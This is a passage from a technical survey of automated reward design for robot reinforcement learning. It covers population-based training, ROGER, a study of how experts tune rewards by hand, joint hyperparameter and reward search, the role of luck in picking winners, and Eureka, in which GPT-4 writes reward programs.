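PBT had already tuned rewards in games, where agents can be compared by wins, whatever their reward weights. It learned players' internal rewards in a first-person shooter, and the weights of shaping terms, which are extra rewards that guide learning, in simulated soccer. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) lists both games among PBT's successes.

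*Sample Factory* (2020) describes a similar experiment in the shooter Doom in more detail. Eight policies trained in parallel, and every 5 million frames PBT multiplied or divided some of their shaping weights by 1.2. The worst 30% copied networks from the best 30%, and the worst 70% changed their settings, the same split that DexPBT later used. When the policies played duels, one copied another only if their win rates differed by at least 0.35, which kept the population more diverse.

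*Scaling Population-Based Reinforcement Learning with GPU Accelerated Simulation* (Shahid, Narang and colleagues, 2024) tested population-based training on four standard Isaac Gym tasks: a four-legged robot on rough terrain, a running humanoid, a hand turning a cube, and a Franka arm picking up a nut. Populations of 4 to 16 policies tuned learning settings, such as the amount of exploration, but not reward weights, so policies could be compared fairly by average return. Populations beat the single-policy baselines on three of the four tasks with PPO, three with SAC and all four with DDPG. Unlike in DexPBT, larger populations were not consistently better.

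The team also ran the nut task on a real arm, with 30 trials per policy. The best policy from a population of eight succeeded 27 times, the worst 21 times and the best baseline policy 19 times. The two-trial gap between the worst population policy and the baseline could easily be chance, but the best policy's eight-trial lead over the baseline is more convincing. Shahid and colleagues describe this as the first transfer of population-trained policies to real hardware.

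NVIDIA includes the DexPBT algorithm in its newer simulator, Isaac Lab. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), this version reproduces the reorientation task in about 16 hours with eight workers, each using one or two newer graphics processors. It works with only one of the reinforcement learning libraries that the simulator supports. In the documentation page *Population Based Training*, the developers recommend at least six workers, so a laboratory with one well-equipped server could run the method.

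### ROGER: weights set by limits instead of rankings

Population-based training is impractical outside simulation because every worker would need its own robot. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) also changes the weights during training, but it uses a formula, so one robot is enough. In its method, ROGER (Reward-Oriented Gains via Embodied Regulation), the engineer sets limits in physical units, such as a maximum tilt, and the formula turns them into weights.

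The reward has a primary term, such as forward speed, and one penalty for each limit. Let Pᵢ be the estimated size of penalty i and τᵢ its limit. At each time step, the rule computes

S = (P₁/τ₁)² + (P₂/τ₂)² + …

Δ = S or 1, whichever is smaller

weight of the primary term = 1 − Δ

weight of penalty i = Δ × (Pᵢ/τᵢ)² / S

The estimates come from recent episodes and include a margin of three standard deviations, so the weights react before the robot reaches a limit. (The printed formula subtracts this margin, presumably because of a sign convention.)

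Suppose the limits on sideways roll and forward pitch are both 0.2 radians, and the estimates are 0.1 for roll and 0.05 for pitch. Then S is 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125, and the weights are 0.69 for speed, 0.25 for roll and 0.06 for pitch. If the roll estimate rises to 0.2, the weights become 0 for speed, 0.94 for roll and 0.06 for pitch. Until the estimates fall again, the policy learns only to tilt less. Because a walking body sways, the weights rise and fall within every stride as well as over the course of training.

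The main test used a simulated Unitree B1, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot, with these two limits and a reward for forward speed. Its controller was a small rhythm-generating network with its own learning rule instead of PPO. The comparison included a fixed penalty weight and CRPO, which trains only on the penalties whenever the robot exceeds a limit by more than a set tolerance. Each method's settings were chosen by grid search.

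| Method | Final speed | Limit violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward only | about 0.6 m/s | frequent, with tilts over 30° |
| Fixed penalty weight | about 0.3 m/s | 3 in 25,000 time steps |
| CRPO | about 0.3 m/s | 0 in 25,000 time steps |
| ROGER | 0.6 m/s | 1 in 50,000 time steps |

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong write that ROGER's speed is 50% higher than that of CRPO and the fixed penalty, but by the speeds they report, it is twice as high.

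The team then trained a real B1 from scratch, with slack safety ropes attached to a wheeled frame that the robot dragged along. It completed all five trials without falling. In each trial it reached 0.1 meters per second after about 10 minutes and 0.3 meters per second after about 40, matching the simulation at the same point in training. A full trial took almost an hour, including pauses to turn the robot around. On a field of steps, the first attempts failed. The robot succeeded only after the team started training from a gait that already stepped in place and lifted the feet high.

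ROGER also works with PPO. A simulated one-legged hopper trained with it covered 20% more distance and used 57% less torque than one trained with the benchmark's default reward. ROGER didn't prevent the hopper from falling, because it assumes that small changes in the policy cause only small changes in how the body moves.

ROGER has no outer loop, so no candidate can be selected by luck or by exploiting the selection score. The engineer still has to think of every limit that matters. With only a torque limit, the hopper tilted about as much as under the default reward, and with only a tilt limit, its torque was about the same as under that reward. The real B1 also learned to take short steps and barely lift its feet on flat ground, which kept it within its tilt limits. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong see this as a sensible way to stay stable while exploring, but neither limit would discourage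 shuffling if the robot's owner wanted longer strides.

### Early leaders and late bloomers

PBT copies whichever worker is ahead now, even if another would be ahead at the end. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured how much accuracy this loses on image recognition. Lowering the learning rate raises accuracy immediately, so PBT lowers it almost from the start, while good hand-made schedules keep it high for much of training. Networks that followed PBT's schedule reached 71.7% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, against 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. Their modified method, FIRE PBT, reached 76.5%. It splits the population into groups and ranks workers by current score in only one of them. In the other groups, it ranks workers by how quickly their networks improve when training continues with the next group's settings.

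Reward weights could mislead PBT in the same way. Suppose one worker has a strong penalty on jerky movement and scores 2, 5, 9 and 14 at four successive checkpoints, while another has a weak penalty and scores 4, 7, 8 and 8. If the first worker copies the second at checkpoint 1 or 2, the strong penalty disappears and the best score is 8 instead of 14. These scores are invented, but the pattern is realistic, since AutoRL's winners also peaked late.

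In this example the score is sound, but PBT acts on it too early. Search-level gaming is a separate risk, because a policy that exploits a flaw in the score also spreads by copying. After a search with independent runs, the engineer can reject a flawed winner and look at the next candidate, but after PBT that candidate may descend from the same policy, and the alternatives are lost unless the team saved old checkpoints.

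Researchers already take precautions against early takeovers. DexPBT uses a delayed start, and *IMPALA* (2018) similarly uses a period of 20 million frames without copying, because very rapid early adaptation reduces diversity. Isaac Lab lets users raise the thresholds for copying for the same reason. But none of these studies measured how often PBT discards reward weights that would have won in the end. To find out, a team could let each discarded worker finish training in a separate run and count how many overtake the policies that replaced them.

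The closest evidence for reward weights comes from DexPBT, where the best worker in the population of 32 learned to put the block back on the table for certain orientations, rotate it there and pick it up again. This is slower than turning the block in the hand but less likely to end in a drop, and Petrenko and colleagues credit it with better long-term results. This worker had a higher discount factor, which makes later rewards count for more, and only the largest population found solutions with discount factors that high. The smaller populations may have discarded similar workers early or never produced any.

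## Weights fitted to one training setup: manual tuning, joint tuning and lucky runs

Reward weights are always found using one learning algorithm and one set of learning settings, and they may work less well with others. The weights of DexPBT's table-turning worker, for example, might have done less well with an ordinary discount factor. Hand-tuned weights have the same problem, and their results are the baseline that automated search has to beat.

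### How experts tune rewards by hand

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from company research divisions and universities, half of whom had most recently designed a reward for a robot. Twenty-two (92%) used trial and error. Eighteen judged a reward by watching the trained agent. Six plotted the return from the reward they were still changing, although returns under different rewards aren't comparable. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it.

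Ma and colleagues also cite the survey as finding that 89% of respondents considered their rewards sub-optimal. Respondents were asked a slightly different question, whether they had seen suboptimal behavior after training, and could give several answers. Four of the 24 said no, so at most 20 (83%) could have said yes. The 89% is probably a share of answers instead of people, since 31 of the 35 answers were some form of yes.

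Booth and colleagues then tested how much a reward depends on the training setup. They used a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world with food and water, where the true score is again the number of steps without hunger. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions, ten times each, using Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. They repeated the training with different discount factors and learning rates and compared how the reward functions ranked.

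The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between settings ranging from 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 training episodes, the agent trained with it spent an average of about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

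Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The team compared 107 reward functions across Q-learning and three neural-network methods, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Only PPO and A2C, which are closely related, agreed noticeably, with a correlation of 0.25.

Some of this disagreement must be noise, because averages over only ten runs are noisy, and that lowers any correlation between rankings. Comparing two batches of runs under identical settings would have shown how much of it is noise, but the published correlations all compare different settings. The extreme case above is reliable, since Booth and colleagues retrained it 1,000 times at each discount factor.

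In the second half of the study, 30 people had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Each tried about four reward functions, and 97% added rewards for subgoals even though every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone. The team solved the task exactly under each submitted reward. For 53% of participants, the best policy under their reward differed from the best policy for the true score in at least some placements of food and water.

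One participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for neither. In the sixteen-square world, the best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which is an example of policy-level gaming. This is presumably because waiting there gives 0.3 on most steps, while a trip to the food risks several steps at −1 on the way back. Most participants (83%) had rated how good each state was on its own, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

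The participants were described as experts, but seven were undergraduates, and passing a class that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. An hour is also much less time than a robotics team would spend. But a team balancing 14 reward terms has a harder job than a participant choosing four numbers.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess (15 of 22) had overfitted their reward, fitting it to one algorithm or set of settings at the expense of others. The criterion was fairly easy to meet. A participant counted if any reward they had tried and rejected beat their final choice by 20,000 steps without hunger, or four per episode, under any one of PPO, A2C and DDQN. When the team instead averaged over the three algorithms, 46% had still rejected a better reward than the one they chose.

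Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, including Booth and Knox, have since proposed a reward alignment metric for practitioners (*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 2025).

### Searching over both kinds of settings

AutoRL's navigation study tuned reward weights first and network sizes afterwards. Booth and colleagues note that tuning in this order may do worse than tuning everything together, because the weights that perform best in the first phase may do so only with the settings used in that phase.

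Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tested joint tuning on four simulated tasks. In LunarLander, a probe has to land quickly. In Ant and Humanoid, a robot walks as far as it can. In Wipe, a robot arm cleans dirt off a table with a sponge. The selection score was landing time, distance or the amount of dirt removed. The tasks have between three and seven reward weights, and the search could also change seven learning settings for PPO or four for SAC. (These counts come from the listed search ranges. The paper's main text swaps them.)

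The search program, DEHB, combines two older methods. One is differential evolution, which builds new candidates from existing ones. It picks three candidates and adds a fraction of the difference between two of them to the third. If the three have velocity weights of 2, 6 and 4 and the fraction is 0.5, the result has a velocity weight of 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 3. The method then combines some values from the result with the rest from another candidate. The steps are large while the candidates are spread out and shrink as the candidates gather around good values.

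The other method, Hyperband, reduces computation by stopping weak candidates early. Many candidates get a short training run, the better ones get a longer run, and the best of those get a full run, with each run three times as long as the one before. For Humanoid, the three lengths are about 0.58, 1.75 and 5.24 million steps. A whole search used as much computation as 133 full runs with PPO or 80 with SAC, far less than AutoRL, which trained 1,000 policies per search.

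The saving is risky because ranking rewards after a ninth of the training would probably drop those that peak late, as some of AutoRL's best did. Dierkes and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

### Where the best weight moves

To see how learning settings and reward weights interact, the team mapped the landing times of PPO policies on LunarLander. The learning settings were the discount factor, the learning rate and λ, which controls how far ahead PPO looks when estimating whether an action turned out better than expected. The reward weights were for distance to the landing platform, speed and tilt. The team varied one learning setting and one reward weight at a time, trying 100 values of each and leaving everything else at its default. It ran training ten times for each of the 10,000 combinations.

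The best distance weight changed a lot with the learning settings, and the best speed weight changed less. The best tilt weight was near zero under almost all settings, so that term could probably be removed. The best discount factor and λ also changed with the distance weight, while the best learning rate hardly changed.

Some of the maps also had sharp boundaries between weights that worked and weights that failed, which a Gaussian process like AutoRL's would smooth out.

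Part of the dependence is simple arithmetic. A reward of w at every step, collected indefinitely, has a discounted total of

w / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. A one-time reward does not grow in this way. The best settings that the search found for Wipe have a weight of 0.594 on touching the table, 82.3 on wiping away dirt, and γ = 0.83. Endless contact is then worth about 3.5. With the same weights and γ = 0.99 it would be worth about 59, enough that resting the sponge on the table might compete with cleaning. Dierkes and colleagues accordingly warn that the weights and learning settings they publish work best as a set.

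### What joint tuning gained

For each task and algorithm, the team ran five separate searches, trained each winner ten more times with new seeds, and took medians:

| Task and score | Algorithm | Reward weights only | Learning settings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, landing time (lower is better) | PPO | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| LunarLander, landing time (lower is better) | SAC | 175 | 194 | 177 |
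| Ant, distance | PPO | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Ant, distance | SAC | 7,927 | 8,282 | 8,199 |
| Humanoid, distance | PPO | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, distance | SAC | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, dirt removed (at most 142) | SAC | 108 | 132 | 136 |

Joint tuning helped most on Humanoid, where it beat the better of the two partial searches by 13% with PPO and 14% with SAC. The untuned defaults reached 4,196 with PPO and 3,273 with SAC. On Ant, tuning the learning settings alone did at least as well as joint tuning. Dierkes and colleagues conclude that joint tuning should be best practice. The strongest reason they offer is that nobody can tell in advance whether the learning settings or the reward weights most need tuning. On Humanoid, tuning the learning settings helped more with PPO, and tuning the reward weights helped more with SAC. The joint search also took little or no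 extra computing, even though it had more values to set.

Evolving the reward weights accounted for only part of the gain from joint tuning. The team ran a version in which DEHB chose the learning settings but picked the reward weights at random. On Humanoid with SAC, this version reached 5,913, about 90% of the way from tuning the learning settings alone (4,881) to full joint tuning (6,033). With PPO it got about halfway. With three weights, most of the benefit may come from trying many values.

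A separate set of searches penalized inconsistency by scoring each policy on its average over many episodes minus the standard deviation between those episodes. A walker that averages 6,000 with a standard deviation of 700 scores 5,300, below a steadier one that averages 5,800 with a standard deviation of 60. This score cut the variation from 12% of the average to 1% on Humanoid with SAC, with no loss of distance, and from 25% to 15% on LunarLander with PPO. It did not help on Wipe. The penalty covers only the episodes of one trained policy, so it doesn't show whether a second training run with the same weights would produce a policy as good. That variation between training runs causes the problem with lucky runs.

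Wipe also has a faulty default reward. An arm can earn more reward by leaving some dirt and keeping the sponge on the table until the episode ends than by cleaning the whole table quickly. Joint tuning removed slightly more dirt than tuning the learning settings alone (136 against 132) but earned less default return (127 against 134). Selecting by default return, as one version of AutoRL did, would have favored the settings that removed less dirt.

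### How much of a winner's score is luck

The amount that luck adds to a winning score is easy to calculate if each run's score is the candidate's true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Suppose every candidate has a true score of 50, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5. The expected best score among n candidates is then 50 + 5 × m(n), where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

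| Candidates, one run each | m(n) | Expected best score | Expected score of a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7 | 50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 66.2 | 50 |

A search of AutoRL's size would thus report an improvement of 16 points where there is none.

Real candidates do differ. Suppose their true scores also vary by 5, so that quality and luck contribute equally. A team with 1,000 training runs can then spend them in different ways:

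| How the team spends 1,000 runs | Winner's measured score | Winner's expected true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates, 1 run each | 72.9 | 61.5 |
| 333 candidates, 3 runs each | 66.8 | 62.6 |
| 100 candidates, 10 runs each | 63.1 | 62.0 |

When each candidate gets only one run, half of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is luck. Repeating runs changes the winner's true quality by only about a point, but it makes the measured score much more accurate. Dierkes and colleagues gave each candidate three runs, which is the best of these options.

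Booth and colleagues' data contain real cases of this. With DDQN, one reward function averaged about 232,000 steps without hunger over ten runs, but only about 139,000 over 30 further runs. The team had chosen it because its results with DDQN and A2C differed so much, and selecting extreme results tends to select lucky ones. Ten runs were also too few to identify the best of the 5,196 reward functions for Q-learning. In 1,000 new runs at a discount factor of 0.8, the reward function that had ranked first at 0.8 averaged about 88,000, while the one that had ranked first at 0.99 averaged about 107,000.

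Noise in reinforcement learning is often not normally distributed, since a robot may either learn to walk or fail completely. Suppose a reward leads to walking, with a score of 100, in 30% of runs and to failure, with a score of 0, in the rest. The best of ten runs will score 100 about 97% of the time, but the average score is 30. The best score is real, but the weights do not reliably reproduce it.

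A lucky training run is less of a problem for a team that puts the winning policy itself on a robot, because the policy keeps any performance it gained through luck in training, though not the part of its score that came from lucky test episodes. If the team instead publishes the reward weights or retrains with them for a new robot, it can expect only the average performance of those weights across training runs.

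### Separate seeds for tuning and testing

The standard remedy is to tune on one set of seeds and report results only from another. In the checklist in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) recommend this split with at least five tuning seeds, for example seeds 0 to 4 for tuning and 5 to 9 for testing. Competing methods should also get the same tuning budget and the same search ranges for the settings they share.

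Test seeds correct the reported number, moving it from the middle column of the table above to the right-hand one, but only more tuning runs can improve the choice of weights. If a team resumes tuning after seeing its test results, its test seeds become tuning seeds.

Five tuning seeds may still be too few. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study of how to compare algorithms, simulated 10,000 experiments. Each used two of six tasks to choose settings, then 250 seeds to measure performance. Conclusions varied more when the settings were chosen with three seeds than with 100. Using 100 seeds is practical for small benchmark tasks but rarely for a humanoid.

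Recent papers mostly follow the rule, but with fewer tuning seeds than the checklist recommends. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tunes on four seeds and reports on ten new ones. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs 200 tuning trials and numbers their seeds from 100,000 upward, so that none can recur in the evaluation. Eureka retrains with its final reward in five independent runs.

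Some evidence suggests that the problem can be mild. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compared models tuned on validation data with models tuned directly on test data, in 30 paired runs. Both methods chose the same settings in many pairs. Tuning on test data gave an average gain about the size of ordinary variation between runs, and it did not change the ranking of architectures. But the study measured test accuracy, apparently in ordinary supervised learning, where runs tend to differ less than in reinforcement learning. In the example above, a gain of one standard deviation would be 5 points, which is more than the gain many reward-tuning papers report.

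New seeds also leave the simulator unchanged, so a policy that exploits a bug in how it handles foot contact will do so under every seed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that agents can overfit to map layouts, simulator bugs and the shaping terms of a particular benchmark, and it recommends different scenarios for training, validation and final testing. For a walking robot, that would mean keeping some terrains or friction levels out of the search.

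### Telling luck from gaming

Retraining the winner with new seeds helps separate luck from search-level gaming. If the score drops back toward the average, the search picked a lucky run. If the score holds and the behavior is still wrong, the score is the problem and more seeds won't help. Krakovna and colleagues similarly attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

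By this test, most of the failures in this section are not search-level gaming. The agent that drinks forever would score close to zero on the true measure, so an outer loop using that measure would reject its reward. A reward that works with DDQN and fails with A2C is less general than its designer may have thought, but the agent trained with DDQN does eat. Selecting wiping robots by default return would be a clear case of gaming, because an arm that dawdles gets a higher score.

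Retraining with the winning weights can mislead when an exploit is rare. Suppose 1% of training runs find a trick that outscores all intended behavior. A search with 100 runs then has a 63% chance of selecting the trick, and a search with 1,000 runs will almost certainly select it. Retraining would usually produce an ordinary policy with a lower score, and the team might dismiss the winner as a lucky run. The run was lucky, but the score still ranks the trick first, so the next large search will probably find it again. The team should watch the winning policy before discarding it.

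## Eureka: a language model writes reward code for Isaac Gym

AutoRL, DexPBT and the joint searches change only the numbers attached to reward terms that a person has written, so they cannot add a missing term or repair a bad formula. Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write the whole reward as a short Python program, including the quantities to reward, the formula for each one and the weights. Eureka then trains a policy in Isaac Gym with this reward, and GPT-4 revises the program based on the training results.

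### Two systems that came first

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, also used GPT-4 but kept the reward terms fixed. Engineers wrote a list of terms for each robot. Each term measures how far some quantity, such as the height of the body, is from a target:

reward = −(w₁e₁² + w₂e₂² + …)

Each e is one such error and each w is its weight. For example, a user might ask a four-legged robot to stand on its back feet. One call to GPT-4 fills in a form that describes the motion, with the body pitched upward and the body's center about 0.65 meters off the ground. Another call turns the form into commands that set the targets. The engineers had chosen default weights that gave the terms similar sizes, and GPT-4 could switch a term off by setting its weight to zero. A planner recomputed the best actions at every control step, so the robot needed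 no reinforcement learning.

Yu and colleagues' system solved 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the language model called ready-made skills such as walking or closing the hand. Without the form, GPT-4's reward for opening a drawer often left out moving the hand to the handle. Yu and colleagues list the fixed terms as a limitation because they make the system more stable but less flexible.

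*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) dropped the fixed terms. An expert describes the simulated world once, as a compact set of Python classes, and GPT-4 can write any reward function using them. The function can have stages, for example rewarding the lift only once the gripper holds the cube. The system runs each program and sends any error messages back to GPT-4. This feedback cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost none. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better, even though Xie and colleagues had tuned the learning settings for the expert rewards.

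In Text2Reward, a user runs the outer loop by watching a video of the trained policy and commenting on it, and GPT-4 then rewrites the reward. When GPT-4 had started from a worked example, two rounds of comments raised the success rate at stacking one cube on another from zero to almost 100%. Comments helped less when the first reward was poor.

One success is ambiguous because the generated reward for a door-opening task omitted the expert's last stage, in which the robot steadies the door. Policies learned faster, and Xie and colleagues wrote that they finished "in a slightly different manner". The success rate did not depend on this stage, and it is unclear whether steadying the door matters.

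| | Language to Rewards | Text2Reward | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the terms | engineers | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| What GPT-4 reads about the robot | a form and a list of commands | classes written by an expert | the simulator's own code |
| How the reward becomes motion | planning at every step | PPO or SAC | PPO |
| What guides revisions | further requests from the user | the user's comments on videos | selection score and training statistics |

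### One round of the search

Eureka needs a task description, the simulator's code and a selection score F. For the running humanoid, F is forward progress per time step. For a hand that has to turn an object to one target orientation after another, it is the number of successes in a row. Each round has six steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the task description, the part of the simulator's code that computes the robot's observations, and general advice on writing rewards.
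2. It writes 16 reward programs independently of one another.
3. Every program that runs trains one policy with PPO, under the task's default settings.
4. Eureka computes F for each policy and picks the best program.
5. A script summarizes in text how each term of that program, and F itself, changed over the course of training.
6. GPT-4 receives the program and the summary and writes 16 new programs.

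For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, which let Eureka try up to 400 programs. AutoRL trained more than twice as many policies to set three or four weights. Each Eureka search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

Sampling 16 programs at a time protects the search against broken code. Even if 80% of GPT-4's programs crashed, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the 16 ran, and every first batch in the experiments contained a working program. The prompt never includes the human-written reward. It also omits most of the simulator's code, which keeps the prompt short and hides the simulator's internals.

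Eureka starts each new round from the best program of the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. It stores the best program overall and returns it at the end. Hazra and Sygkounas (2025), in *REvolve*, call this strategy greedy. Their system also evolves reward programs, but uses human judgments in place of F.

### What GPT-4 learns from a training run

A single score shows that a reward worked badly but not why. Ma and colleagues therefore ask GPT-4 to make every program report its terms separately, and the script lists their values at about ten points during training. They call this text reward reflection. The prompt advises GPT-4 to use it to decide what to change. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward, and if one term is much larger than the rest, it should rescale that term. If a term barely changes, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite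 or discard it because, according to the prompt, reinforcement learning cannot optimize it as written.

The advice about terms that barely change is questionable, because a term can also stay constant when the robot is already doing what it should. In one of the published searches for the humanoid, the posture term rewarded a high torso and stayed between 3.02 and 3.33 throughout the run, while the speed term climbed from about 1 to more than 200. GPT-4 wrote that the posture term had little impact, but a humanoid that always kept its torso up would produce the same numbers. GPT-4 rescaled the term instead of deleting it, and F rose from 3.79 to 4.37. But a term that guards against bad behavior will often appear to have little effect in such a summary, and deleting it won't lower F unless F measures that behavior.

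### Three edits to one reward

Ma and colleagues use a program for the hand that turns an object to illustrate the kinds of change GPT-4 makes. In the table, d is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip and v is how fast the object spins.

| Part of the program | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | exp(−20 × rotation error) | exp(−30 × rotation error) |
| Finger distance | d | exp(−10 × d) |
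| Spin | no such term | exp(−5 × (v − 0.5)) if v is above 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Total reward | rotation + distance | 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin |

The rotation edit changes a constant, which a search over numbers could also do. The distance edit changes the formula and fixes a mistake. As printed, the old version added the distance itself to the reward, so the hand was rewarded for keeping its fingers away from the object, and no positive weight could have corrected this.

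The spin edit adds a new term that is meant to discourage fast spinning, but the term contains a mistake. Its exponential shrinks as v grows. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6, 0.08 at 1 and almost zero at 2, so the hand can avoid it by spinning the object faster.

A full search log in the paper's appendix has the same error with different constants. According to GPT-4's explanation, the new term penalizes large angular velocities, but it penalizes only a narrow band of speeds just above 5. F still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 between the two rounds. The improvement can't have come from the effect described, and it may well have been luck, since each program had only one training run.

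Eureka's rewards are easier to read than human ones. Ma and colleagues show a human reward full of commented-out formulas next to a tidy generated one for the same task, in which two hands push two blocks to separate goals. The generated reward may be wrong, though, because it rewards moving a single object position toward both the left and the right goal and never refers to a second block. Readable code lets an engineer find such problems, but the engineer has to check what the code computes, because the comments and GPT-4's explanations can be wrong.

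GPT-4 also chose the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 itself. Eureka has no step that systematically tries nearby values. Later systems set the weights with a numerical search.

### Results on 29 tasks

The experiments covered nine standard Isaac Gym tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run, and 20 tasks from the Bidexterous Manipulation benchmark, in which two simulated hands throw objects, open doors or pour from a kettle. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with the reward written by the benchmark's own researchers ("Human"), with F used directly as the training reward ("Sparse"), and with a version of Language to Rewards that they rebuilt for these tasks.

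On the Isaac tasks, the units of F differ from task to task, so they report a human-normalized score:

score = (method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

Each name stands for the value of F that the trained policies reach. If training on F alone gives a speed of 1, the human reward gives 6 and Eureka gives 8, then Eureka's score is 7/5 = 1.4. A score of 1 normally means parity with the human reward. (If the human reward does worse than training on F alone, the absolute value gives the human reward a score of −1.)

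The score becomes very large when the human reward hardly improves on the sparse one. On a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet drawer, one Eureka reward scored 11.98. F on this task is a success rate and can't exceed 1, so the human reward's success rate must have been within about eight percentage points of the sparse reward's. The 11.98 is high more because the baseline is weak than because Eureka's reward is strong.

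Ma and colleagues limit this effect by clipping each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Their reported improvement of 52% presumably corresponds to an average of 1.52. A minority of tasks could still account for most of the improvement. If 8 of the 29 tasks reached the cap and the other 21 only matched the human reward, the average would be 1.55.

The other headline claim is that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks. In the results section, this figure corresponds to 24 of 29 tasks, made up of all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, on which Eureka "exceeds or performs on par to human level". If there were any ties, Eureka therefore outperformed the experts on less than 83% of the tasks.

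Even so, there is strong evidence that Eureka produces good rewards, as measured by F. On the two-handed tasks, Eureka's lead over every baseline was statistically significant across 100 training runs per method. Eureka also worked in another simulator, MuJoCo, with almost the same prompt. Its humanoid there reached a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the standard reward.

The rebuilt Language to Rewards performed about as well as Eureka only on simple tasks such as balancing a pole. Its terms resembled those in the human rewards, but it weighted them all equally. On the humanoid task it combined torso height, speed and heading and scored 0. Eureka was ahead after one round, when both systems had produced 16 programs.

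### Which parts of Eureka matter

Ma and colleagues removed the per-term summaries and gave GPT-4 only the values of F over time. The average normalized score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, and the drop was larger on tasks with many state variables. They also tested whether revising between rounds helps or whether Eureka only benefits from many attempts. A version that wrote 32 programs at once, with no revision, did worse on both benchmarks than two rounds of 16.

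The comparison is fair because both versions tried 32 programs, and it shows that GPT-4 can use the results of a first round of training to write better rewards. But the paper's claim that its evolutionary search is "indispensable" goes further than this test supports. Nobody compared five full rounds with 80 first attempts, and the advantage of revision might shrink or grow with a larger budget.

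Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered the scores, but Eureka still matched or beat the human-written reward on most Isaac tasks. The outer loop can apparently make up for some of a weaker model's mistakes by discarding its bad reward programs.

Eureka also helped train a simulated hand to spin a pen between its fingers, a task that had no human reward for comparison. It wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations. Ma and colleagues trained a policy with that reward and then continued training it on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Policies trained with only one of the two stages could not complete a single cycle.

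### Is this better than a human expert?

The comparison with human rewards favors Eureka because F is used both to select its rewards and to evaluate them. Eureka picks the best of up to 400 programs by their scores on F, then compares the winner on F with a human reward that nobody had tuned against it. Ma and colleagues did use learning settings tuned for the human rewards, which is a real handicap for Eureka because a reward's ranking depends heavily on such settings. But testing whether GPT-4 designs rewards better than people do would also require giving the human reward 400 training runs and tuning it against F.

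One of their experiments comes close to that test. They replaced Eureka's first round with the human reward and let the search improve it. On every task they tried, the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka. In pouring from a kettle into a bucket, one round of edits raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91.

The code shows that the kettle reward failed because its pouring term penalized hands for reaching both handles while the spout was still far from the bucket. The term is active only when both hands are near their handles, and it equals 0.5 − 2D, where D is the distance in meters between the spout and the bucket, so it is negative when D is above 0.25. GPT-4 changed the formula to 1 − 2D, multiplied it by 5 and shrank the terms for hand distance. The new term is negative only when D is above 0.5. With both hands near the handles and the spout at 0.4 meters, the term contributed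 −0.3 before the edit and 1 after it.

The repair used only quantities already in the human reward, with different constants and an exponential applied to the hand distances. This suggests that the human reward for this task was unfinished, and that a person who searched for a higher success rate might have fixed it too. Ma and colleagues similarly conclude that people know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

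Ma and colleagues trained each final reward in five fresh runs, took the highest F among ten checkpoints of each run, and averaged the five maxima. The fresh runs protect the reported number against lucky seeds, which matters because Eureka gives each candidate only one training run during the search.

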